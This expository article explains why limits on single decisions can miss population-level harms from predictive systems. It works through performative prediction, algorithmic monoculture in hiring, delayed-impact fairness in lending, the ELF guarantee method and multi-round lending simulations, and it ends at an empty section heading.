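# Limiting the population-level harms of predictive systems when every single decision looks acceptable

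## Why limits on single decisions can miss harm to a population

A predictive system is software that estimates something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or finish a video, so that someone can act on the estimate. Banks, employers, police forces and social media companies all use such systems, and many of the rules they must follow apply to one decision at a time. For example, a lender must have a reason for refusing a particular loan, and a platform must not show a particular post. A per-decision constraint is a rule like these, which someone can check by looking at a single decision, prediction or output. Such constraints are appealing because an auditor needs only the case file, and the person affected has something specific to complain about.

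Some harms don't appear in any single decision. Suppose each recommendation in a news feed moves a reader's opinion by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, and the operator has promised that no recommendation will move anyone by more than 0.05. Every recommendation is within the limit. But a reader who gets twenty a day will see 2,000 in a little over three months, and if they all push the same way, her opinion will move 20 points. If the pushes went in random directions, the same 2,000 would typically leave her within about half a point of where she started. The two cases differ only in whether the pushes align, which nobody can tell by inspecting one recommendation.

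A tighter limit on each decision can bound the total shift, but only crudely, and only if the operator knows the number of decisions in advance. To guarantee a total shift of at most one point over 2,000 recommendations, the operator would have to cap each one at 0.0005 points, a twentieth of the actual effect. That cap would also forbid the random feed, which did no harm, and the guarantee would no longer hold if readers saw 4,000 items.

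### Four places to write a limit

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves. Let $D_0$ be the population before anyone deploys the model, $H$ some quantity worth limiting, and $c$ the limit. A per-decision constraint needs only a measure $h$ of the harm in one decision $a$ about one person $x$:

$$h(x,a) \le c \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } a.$$

A static constraint applies to group statistics, which someone calculates on the population as it is now:

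$$H(\theta, D_0) \le c.$$

Equal approval rates are the standard example. Here $H$ is the gap between a lender's approval rates for group A and group B. This is already a group-level rule, since no single application can satisfy or break it. But it is static, because the calculation leaves out next year's applicants and any effect this year's decisions have on them.

Even for a fixed population, the measured harm depends on which decisions one pools, and an average over many jobs can hide harm in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the recommendations of pymetrics, a company whose screening models serve many employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US guidance uses as a threshold for concern. When positions were measured separately,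 about 11% failed the same test for Black applicants.

The next place to write a limit is on the population that the model helps to produce:

$$H(\theta, D(\theta)) \le c.$$

The induced distribution $D(\theta)$ is the population data that results once model θ is in use. Comparing rules on $D(\theta)$ instead of the old data, $D_0$, can change which rule is better. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules on both and shows that a rule can offer the best available trade-off between the lender's losses and fairness on $D_0$, yet a fairer rule can leave one side better off and neither worse off after deployment than the original rule would.

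Finally, a limit can cover the whole path over time, with $\theta_t$ and $D_t$ for the model and population at time $t$:

$$\max_{t \le T} H(\theta_t, D_t) - H(\theta_0, D_0) \le c.$$

*FairSense* (2025), which evaluates simulated histories of a system, offers both a maximum and an average measure of the increase in unfairness, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an approval gap is 2, 12, 2 and 2 percentage points over four years. The average increase over the starting value is 2.5 points, and the maximum increase is 10. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) is stricter and requires the fairness condition to hold at every step.

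Limits on the induced distribution and on the path are both aggregate constraints, which means they apply to a property of the whole population or market, including how it changes after deployment. They also require more knowledge, because someone has to predict how people will respond to the model, or deploy it and observe how they respond.

### How harm gets past a check on single decisions

The news feed is a case of accumulation. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that accumulation also raises a problem of legitimacy. In one of their examples, claimants can contest each decision of a welfare assessment system, yet the decisions together disadvantage a group. Officials didn't intend this pattern, and individual appeals can't address it. The researchers conclude that some institution must monitor the pattern continuously and have the power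 to correct it. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often such patterns arise.

Harm can also arise because people respond to predictions. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. If she defaults, later lenders see a lower credit score. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a more serious medical case in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. An auditor who compares that prediction with the outcome will mark it correct. Responses can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a hospital follows up with patients whom a model flags as likely to return, fewer of them return, and a useful model looks inaccurate.

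Coupling between decision makers is harder to spot because it can leave every firm's own statistics unchanged. Suppose ten lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and cutoff, the chance is 20%. Each lender's rejection rate and the reason on file for each refusal are the same in both cases, so a regulator who audited the lenders separately would find no difference. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision maker.

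Real markets fall between those extremes. The pymetrics data cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended against 4% for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the results fitted independence well. They also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. No applicant failed all 495, but under a realistic spread of applications, the share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications per person, compared with 10 under independence.

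This can happen even when firms use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to agree even when they are wrong. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from ten providers choose between pairs of synthetic job applicants. The rate at which all ten excluded an applicant was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants to jobs, which probably explains some of the new agreement. It doesn't explain all of it, since the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mostly because of a bias against older applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that an algorithm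 can be more accurate for each firm that uses it alone and still lower the quality of decisions when all of them adopt it.

A good objection to the lending example comes from Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. A shared ranking may therefore change who goes without a job, but not how many do. They make an exception for markets where every firm accepts anyone above a set score, as the ten lenders do. Credit probably fits this exception better than hiring does, because a bank isn't limited to a fixed number of borrowers. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past a screening algorithm does much good for someone who doesn't get the job, which is a reason to read the 4% figure as a measure of lost access to recruiters and not of unemployment.

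The remaining way that limits on single decisions can miss harm is path dependence, where removing a cause does not undo its effect. If a search engine wrongly demotes a shop for a year and the shop closes, restoring its rank doesn't reopen it. Engin and colleagues worry about this in public infrastructure, where a benefits or policing system can restrict what later governments can do in practice.

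Slow recovery is a different problem. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, model a population whose average $p_t$ remembers its past. Without any influence from predictions, it follows

$$p_{t+1} = \lambda p_t + (1-\lambda)\pi,$$

where π is the long-run average and λ, which is below 1, sets the strength of memory. With λ = 0.9, about 35% of a disturbance remains after ten rounds, but eventually it all fades. A regulator can afford to correct that kind of harm late. With the shop, only a limit that binds along the way will help.

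### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the population's response a general mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a numerical measure of error. Performative prediction is the theory of what happens when the model changes the data. Its central quantity, the performative risk, is a model's expected loss on the distribution it induces:

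$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $Z$ is a data point, such as a borrower's record and whether she repaid, and $\ell$ is the loss. Because θ appears twice, a firm can lower its loss in two ways. It can fit people better as they are, or it can push them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares the earlier paper's main title.

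How strongly people respond is the sensitivity, ε. A distribution map $D(\cdot)$ is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0.2 and a company changes its model by half a unit, the population data moves by at most 0.1. If ε is 0, nobody responds to the change and the problem is static again.

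Two notions of a good model now come apart. A performatively stable model is the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta PR(\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin and two groups, $X = 1$ and $X = -1$. The model predicts the outcome with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the groups already differ and the prediction widens the difference. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

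When μ and ε are both 0.2, the groups' actual rates would be 70% and 30% if the model predicted 50% for everyone. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates that result. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people more predictable. In Tsoy and colleagues' model, too, minimizing performative risk can drive the population's average to extremes when people move toward predictions. Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk therefore doesn't protect against polarization.

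Stability is an even weaker guarantee. Checking for it involves collecting fresh data, retraining, and seeing whether anything improves. These data describe only the population that the current model induces, so they don't show how a different model would have done after its own deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Stability is still attractive in practice because it is easy to check and because repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the model.

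In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however outcomes depend on the forecasts, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. Accurate here means that predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and across a chosen collection of groups and tests. Predictions that are accurate in this sense may still be terrible ones to make.

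In his example, an event happens with probability $p + 0.01$ if the published forecast $p$ is at most one half, and $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and her predictions are stable up to a negligible error. Her expected squared error is about 1/4, the worst possible in this setting. If she had forecast 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and her expected squared error would have been 0.01.

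A forecast of 100% does equally well, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a loan default, the prediction loss is the same in a town where almost nobody defaults as in one where almost everybody does. Measuring accuracy therefore can't limit defaults, and anyone who wants to limit them has to do so directly.

### Hard limits and penalties

That still leaves a choice about how to write the limit into a system's objective. Let $f(\theta)$ be the cost a company wants to minimize, and shorten the harm to $H(\theta)$. A hard limit and a penalty look like this:

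$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \ \text{ subject to } \ H(\theta) \le c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta f(\theta) + w\,H(\theta).$$

The hard limit rules out any model whose harm exceeds $c$. The penalty counts harm against a model at a rate $w$ but doesn't forbid any amount of it. Anyone with the data can check a promise to keep polarization below 10 points, which is a hard limit, but no level of polarization would break a promise to give it a weight of 3.

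Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that engineers use fixed penalties too readily when a requirement is non-negotiable. The penalty's weight, $w$, sets the rate at which harm is traded against the objective, but the resulting level of harm depends on training. In one of their examples, about the size of a neural network, finding a weight that came close to the required level took seven training runs. Sometimes no such weight exists. If the task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and π/2 while keeping $\sin x$ below some $c$ between 0 and 1, every weight under 1 gives $\sin x = 1$, a full violation. Every weight over 1 gives $\sin x = 0$, which sacrifices the objective completely. Fixed penalties also make it harder to hold a company accountable, because it can describe lowering $w$ as tuning, whereas raising $c$ visibly relaxes the rule.

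Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for softer aims, where some harm is tolerable and the question is how much to give up to reduce it. They also concede that a model can meet a hard limit on its training data and break it on new data. This risk is inherent in limits on aggregate harm, because deploying the model changes the population on which the limit has to hold.

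## Loans: fairness rules that can lower a group's credit scores

A borrower's credit score goes up if she repays a loan and down if she defaults, so a bank's lending decisions affect the scores of next year's applicants. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied two common static constraints, equal approval rates and equal true positive rates. The second requires a bank to approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay. Both rules are meant to protect a disadvantaged group, but Liu and colleagues proved that either one can raise that group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some cases the group would do better if the bank just maximized profit.

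### How lending moves a group's average score

The model covers a single round of lending, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it fits easily into the theory of performative prediction. Let $\pi_j(x)$ be the share of group $j$ with credit score $x$. The bank's selection policy, $\tau_j(x)$, is the share of those people who get a loan. A borrower with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, so the bank's expected profit on her, $u(x)$, and the expected change in her score, $\Delta(x)$, are

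$$u(x) = u_+\rho(x) + u_-(1-\rho(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\rho(x) + c_-(1-\rho(x)).$$

The bank makes $u_+$ on a repaid loan and $u_-$, a negative number, on a default. The borrower's score changes by $c_+$ or $c_-$ points. The average change across the group is

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Rejected applicants add nothing to this sum, because the model assumes that a refusal leaves scores unchanged on average.

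In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points if she repays and falls 150 if she defaults. Then $\Delta(x) = 225\rho(x) - 150$, so a loan raises her score on average only if her chance of repaying is above 2/3. In one setting, the bank makes 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so $u(x) = 5\rho(x) - 4$ and it lends only to borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 0.8.

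An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying falls between the two cutoffs. A loan would raise her score by about 19 points on average, but the bank turns her down because it would expect to lose 0.25 on the loan. She would benefit from a lower threshold. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average, so a threshold low enough to include her would harm her.

An invented group A illustrates the effect on a whole group. It has five bands of equal size, whose members repay with probability 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The bank lends to the top band first and moves down as it lends more widely.

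| Share of A with loans | Repayment chance in the last band added | Score change per loan in that band | Bank's profit per loan in that band | Average score change across A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −82.5 | −2.5 | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −127.5 | −3.5 | −37.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the last column against the first the outcome curve. It bends downward throughout because the bank lends to its best applicants first, so each further loan does less good than the one before. A profit-maximizing bank stops at an approval rate of 20%, which raises A's average by 10.5 points. The curve peaks at 40%, where the next borrower's chance of repaying drops below 2/3. The gain stays above 10.5 points until the approval rate reaches 44%. Between 44% and about 65%, lending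 still raises the average, but by less than 10.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Beyond about 65%, lending lowers the average, which they call active harm.

Profit maximization can't cause active harm in this model if every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. That holds here because loans are profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 0.8, and they raise scores on average when it is above 2/3. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary bank loans, since the bank can lose everything it lent and gain only the interest. It probably fails for lenders who recover most of their money through collateral or fees. A lender that lost only as much on a default as it made on a repaid loan would lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and its borrowers with chances between 1/2 and 2/3 would lose points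 on average.

### Why equal approval rates can overshoot

The example also includes a group B, in which 70% of applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 30% have a 50% chance. A profit-maximizing bank lends to 70% of B and 20% of A. If the law requires equal approval rates, the bank will accept losses on loans to A to keep its profitable loans to B.

The shared lending rate the bank chooses depends on the size of the groups. Suppose A makes up 18% of applicants. If the bank raises both groups' rates from 60% to 70%, it gains 0.75 on each new loan to B and loses 2.5 on each new loan to A, but B has so many more applicants that total profit rises. The bank lends to 70% of both groups, and A's average score falls by 3.75 points. If the groups are the same size, the losses on A have a larger effect on total profit, so the bank stops at 40%. A's average score then rises by 12 points,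 which is more than under profit maximization. But many members of B who would very probably have repaid no longer get loans, and B's average gain drops from about 45 points to about 26.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version. Under equal approval rates, the bank lends until its expected profits on the marginal borrowers, the last ones it accepts in each group, cancel out when weighted by group size. With a loss of 4 for every 1 gained, this means that the marginal borrowers' repayment chances must average 0.8:

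$$g_A\,\rho_A + g_B\,\rho_B = 0.8,$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. If A's share is 18%, its marginal borrower falls below 2/3 as soon as B's has a repayment chance above 83%. With groups of equal size, that happens only when B's is above 93%. A small minority is therefore the group most exposed to harm from a rule meant to protect it.

Requiring equal true positive rates does less harm in this example. When A is 18% of applicants, the bank lends to about 58% of A and the group's average score rises by 5.4 points, which is relative harm but not active harm. Liu and colleagues show that this rule is always the safer one under three conditions: the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with one shifted below the other; the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score; and lending to everyone above A's average score would help A.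 Without such conditions, either rule can be safer.

Requiring equal true positive rates can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of A had a 95% chance of repaying and the rest of A had a 5% chance. A profit-maximizing bank would lend to only 30% of A, compared with 70% of B. But those loans would reach 89% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 82% in B. The bank could equalize these rates by lending to fewer people in A. This happens because of inequality within A, which comparing the two groups' approval rates doesn't reveal.

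A softer rule has the same problem. Liu and colleagues also studied a bank that is penalized for unequal rates. They found that as the penalty grows, the bank's policy moves from profit maximization toward the hard rule. The policy can pass the peak of the outcome curve along the way, and the penalty gives the bank no reason to stop at the peak.

### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues tested whether real score distributions could produce the harmful case, using 301,536 credit scores of Black and white consumers from 2003, published by the US Federal Reserve. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. Consumers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers used national statistics to set the population at 18% Black and 82% white.

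When the bank lost 4 times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while profit maximization and equal true positive rates raised it by similar amounts. When the bank lost 10 times as much, none of the three policies lowered the group's average score. At that ratio, the bank needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even, so it approves fewer applicants in every group and the equalized approval rate is lower. A regulator who imposed equal approval rates could therefore help borrowers in one credit market and hurt them in another, even if the applicants were identical.

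The repayment rates come from data, while the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The simulation shows that active harm is possible with realistic scores, but not how many points anyone has lost because of an actual lending rule.

The assumption about refusals matters just as much. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal has no effect on a score on average, reasoning that it does little compared with a default. Valdrighi and colleagues, who use the same scores, take 50 points off every rejected applicant in their main simulations. If that penalty is right, a loan is better for the borrower than a refusal when $225\rho - 150 > -50$, that is, when her chance of repaying is above 44%. Much of the lending that looks harmful with a cutoff of 2/3 would then do less harm than a refusal.

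A fairness rule has more room to do good when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay. Suppose the bank gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying when her actual chance is 70%. Lending to her looks harmful by the bank's estimate but would help her. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores lends too little to that group, whether it maximizes profit or equalizes approval rates. The same is true when it equalizes true positive rates, if a further condition holds.

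Banks have trouble checking for such errors because they see repayment outcomes only for people they lend to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that measuring fairness only among approved applicants can hide a gap completely. The measured gap in true positive rates, for example, is always zero, because everyone in the sample got a loan. Predicting the missing outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same error per person distorts the average more in a group with more missing outcomes. If a bank rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and its predictions for rejected people are 10 percentage points too high in both, its estimate of the gap in ability to repay will be off by 4 points.

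Valdrighi and colleagues also found a case where lowering the threshold benefits the lender. Their fairness objective reduces the rejection rate of the worse-off group and never lowers either group's approval rate. Lending to someone just below the cutoff costs the lender little at first. If the borrower repays, her score rises and her next loan is profitable, and if she defaults, the lender can reject her next application. When repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, the lender could cut the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 without changing the threshold for white applicants. For any smaller cut, some fairer policy would have been at least as good for both sides after deployment.

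But a policy that benefits the lender can still harm borrowers. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, their average ability to repay fell. The lender's accuracy rose because people who had defaulted were now easy to identify as bad risks, and it correctly rejected them. A lender that judged its fairness policy by later accuracy would have considered this a success.

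### Putting the limit on the outcome itself

If the aim is to raise a group's scores, the obvious alternative to equalizing approvals is to target the scores. Liu and colleagues propose that the bank choose its lending to group A by solving

$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_{\max} - U(\tau) < k,$$

where $U$ is the bank's total expected profit, $U_{\max}$ is the highest profit it could make, and $k$ is the amount it is willing to give up. The solution is to lend to A until the outcome curve peaks or the budget runs out, whichever comes first. In the example with A at 18% of applicants, reaching the peak would cost the bank 4% of its profit. Equal approval rates would cost it 26% and lower A's scores.

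A regulator could swap the objective and the constraint, letting the bank maximize profit as long as $\Delta\mu_A$ stays above some minimum, which would be an aggregate constraint. In either form, the solution gives group A its own threshold, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific thresholds may face legal challenges. This could be a real obstacle, as *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes earlier work in which forbidding any direct use of group membership hindered long-term fairness.

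The bigger difficulty is knowing $\Delta(x)$. If a default actually lowers a borrower's score by 300 points rather than 150, the borrower's cutoff rises from 2/3 to 0.8. The second band in the table would then lose 37.5 points per loan instead of gaining 7.5, and a bank using the original formula would harm the people it meant to help.

### Estimating the effect from past decisions

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm that doesn't need a formula for $\Delta(x)$. They call it ELF, for Enforcing Long-term Fairness. It learns from records of an earlier model's decisions and what happened to people afterward. In their running example, a bank knows each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision and wants a new model that won't leave group A worse off than the old one did. If $I_0$ is A's average savings rate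 under the old model and $I_\theta$ is an applicant's savings rate under a new model θ, the limit is

$$g(\theta) = I_0 - \mathbb{E}[I_\theta \mid \text{group A}] \le 0.$$

Nobody has observed $I_\theta$, because the new model hasn't made any decisions yet. ELF estimates it by importance weighting, which means counting past cases more or less heavily depending on how often the new model would make the same prediction:

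$$\hat I_\theta = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\hat y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(\hat y \mid x)}\, I.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the old model's prediction for an applicant with features $x$, and $I$ is her actual outcome. Suppose the old model approved half of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 80%. Each past approval gets a weight of 1.6 and each past refusal a weight of 0.4. If approved applicants later saved 10% of their income and refused applicants 5%, the weighted average is 9%, which is the average savings rate the new model would produce.

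This is only an estimate, and a bank that searched through thousands of models would probably find one that looked harmless by luck. ELF therefore splits the records in two. It uses one part (60% in the experiments) to find an accurate model that seems likely to meet the limit. It then tests that single model on the remaining records by calculating an upper confidence bound on $g$:

$$U = \bar g + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

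In this formula, $\bar g$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ individual estimates of $g$ from group A, $\delta$ is the risk of error that the user accepts, and $t$ is the matching value from Student's t distribution. ELF returns the model if $U$ is below zero and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

For example, suppose the estimates suggest that A's savings rate will rise by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the bank accepts a 10% risk. With 400 people in the test, $U$ is about +0.01 and the model fails. With 1,600 people and the same averages, $U$ is about −0.24 and it passes. The bank thus needs evidence that the model is safe, and having too little data makes the model more likely to fail.

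Weber and colleagues prove that, given their assumptions, ELF has at most a δ chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. They also prove that with enough data it will almost certainly find an acceptable model if one exists. The guarantee covers the average for the group, so some members can still end up worse off. If a bank sets a separate limit for each of two groups, with δ at 10% for each, the chance of breaking at least one limit could be as high as 20%.

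One test of ELF used records of young people in the US foster care system and a model that predicted whether they would have a full-time job after leaving care. The limits required that neither Black nor white youth do worse on average than under the previous model, with a 10% risk of error for each limit. In 500 trials at each dataset size, every model that ELF returned met both limits. The comparison methods, including several that enforce static constraints, always broke the limit for Black youth and often or always broke the one for white youth.

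In exchange, ELF needed more data and lost some accuracy. It returned no models with fewer than 1,000 records, and with 4,096 it returned a model in 91% of trials. With 1,000 records, its models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the competing methods, but the gap narrowed as the data grew. When Weber and colleagues weakened the link between predictions and later outcomes, ELF needed more records, because a small effect is hard to tell from noise.

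These results are less impressive than they look because Weber and colleagues generated the delayed impact from a formula. In the main experiment, this impact was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for no job) plus random noise that didn't depend on the model. A positive prediction therefore always helped, and a new model met the limits exactly when it predicted jobs at least as often as the old one for each race. The static methods probably failed because equalizing error rates or approval rates doesn't require a new model to predict jobs as often as the old one. The experiment didn't include the situation that worried Liu and colleagues, where extra approvals start to do harm.

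A regulator with access to later outcomes could use ELF's final test to check any model that a bank submits, but would have to restrict resubmissions. If a bank submitted twenty harmful models, each with a 10% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance of at least one passing would be 88%. The test can't repair a model that fails. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents a method that can, by discarding some of an existing model's outputs until its expected risk is low enough. This method limits average risk, whereas ELF limits the probability of approving a bad model, and neither guarantee is strictly stronger.

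### What ELF has to assume

Importance weighting works only if the old model sometimes made the decisions that the new one would make. A bank that has always refused applicants who score below 650 has no record of how loans affect applicants who score 620, and the formula would divide by zero. Weber and colleagues point out that many modern models give every prediction some probability, which technically satisfies this assumption. But if the old model approved such applicants 1% of the time and the new one would approve 80%, each past approval counts 80 times. The bound becomes very wide, and ELF will usually return no model.

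The bank could fill the gap by lending at random to some people it would normally refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that such exploration can be unethical, and give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip. Random lending seems easier to defend for people just below the bank's cutoff, who would be expected to benefit under Liu's model, than for people who will probably default.

ELF also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected its data. This is hard to satisfy when the outcome takes years to appear. If a bank collects decisions for a year and measures savings two years after each one, its newest complete records are two years old when it tests a model, and its oldest are three. A recession in between could turn a loan that used to help people into one that hurts them, and the confidence bound wouldn't reflect the change. Weber and colleagues name this assumption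 as ELF's main limitation. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), Chandak and colleagues extended this family of guarantees to changing environments in 2020. Any such method still has to assume something about how the environment changes, because no one can observe future outcomes.

The remaining assumption matters most for limiting aggregate harm. ELF requires that a given prediction affect a person the same way whichever model is in use. Weber and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to a borrower which type of software approved her loan. That is true of a single borrower, but a new model also changes how many other people get loans. Suppose a bank used to finance 50 taxis in a town and its borrowers did well. If a new model finances 500, there may not be enough passengers, and the old records will overstate the benefit of every loan. Drivers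 who never borrowed from the bank would lose income too. This is a spillover, an effect that treating some people has on others who were not treated. ELF can detect slow harm to individuals, such as a fall in savings two years after a loan, but its weights can't account for harm that arises only because the bank made the same decision about many people at once.

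## Simulated lending: following a rule over many rounds

ELF learns from a bank's old records, which describe applicants' behavior under the bank's old rule. If a new rule changed who applies for loans, those records wouldn't show it. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary credit datasets all have this problem, because each is a snapshot taken under one acceptance rule. A lender could try several rules on real applicants and follow them for years, but to measure how much a bad rule harms a group, it would have to use a rule it expected to harm that group. Palit and colleagues consider this ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending law, so they and others test lending rules on simulated borrowers instead.

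A lending simulation needs a starting population, a lender with a rule, and a description of how people's finances and behavior change after each decision. Real data can supply the population, but researchers mostly assume how people respond, and the results can depend heavily on those assumptions.

### From one round to many

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and other Google researchers released ML-fairness-gym, a set of software components for building such simulations. Its lending example extends Liu and colleagues' one-round model to many rounds (Srinivasan, 2020). One applicant arrives each round, and if she gets a loan, its outcome changes her group's average score before the next round. The researchers compared a lender that maximized profit with one that also had to equalize true positive rates in every round.

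According to SwissCognitive's *Google's New ML Fairness Gym Has a Clear Mission* (2020), the lender with the fairness rule sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximizing lender would. It lent the group too much, and the gap in credit scores widened. The harm Liu and colleagues found in a single round can therefore build up over time.

The simulation also showed that equal true positive rates in every round don't guarantee equal rates over the whole period, a problem that can't appear in a one-round model. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in year one and 40% in year two, in both groups. Group A has 100 such people in year one and 300 in year two, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the lender has approved 50% of the people in A who would repay and 70% of those in B. A regulator who checks each year separately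 would miss this 20-point gap. A limit on true positive rates therefore has to specify the period it covers.

### One rule with opposite effects

Liu and colleagues assumed that a loan changes a borrower's score only through repayment or default. But approval might also change how hard people try. Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), modeled this directly. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of a group that is able to repay in round $t$. Then

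$$\alpha_{t+1} = q_1\,\alpha_t + q_0\,(1-\alpha_t),$$

where $q_1$ is the chance that someone who is able to repay stays able, and $q_0$ is the chance that someone who isn't able becomes so. Both depend on the lender's threshold, because people respond differently to approval and refusal.

Zhang and colleagues contrast two ways people may respond to a lending decision. Approval may give them a "leg-up", for example by letting them invest in a business, or it may make them complacent, so that a refusal does more to improve their finances. The difference matters because a fairness rule can change how many people in each group are approved. In an invented example, a lender approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B without the rule, and 60% of each group with it.

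| Response to approval | Able to repay after approval (A, B) | Able to repay after refusal (A, B) | Gap without the rule | Gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 70%, 80% | 40%, 50% | 16 points | 10 points |
| Complacency | 40%, 50% | 70%, 80% | 4 points | 10 points |

Equal approval rates narrow the gap if approval helps people and widen it if approval makes them complacent. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for both equal approval rates and equal true positive rates. They assume that the two groups differ in how they respond, that equally able people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that the population has only one possible long-run state. Whether the gap narrows or widens, the group that was behind stays behind.

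Zhang and colleagues show that if equally able people tend to score differently in the two groups, a lender that equalizes either rate can create a gap between groups that would have ended up equal without any rule. In other cases, equalizing approval rates can reverse which group is behind.

Zhang and colleagues then ran simulations on US credit scores, assuming that approval helps. Equal approval rates generally left Black and white borrowers closer together than equal true positive rates did. But they chose the response rates themselves, and they warn that these can be extremely hard to measure in practice and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse the conclusion. A regulator who doesn't know whether approval helps or hurts therefore can't tell whether the rule will widen or narrow the gap.

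### Eutopia: when people can stop applying

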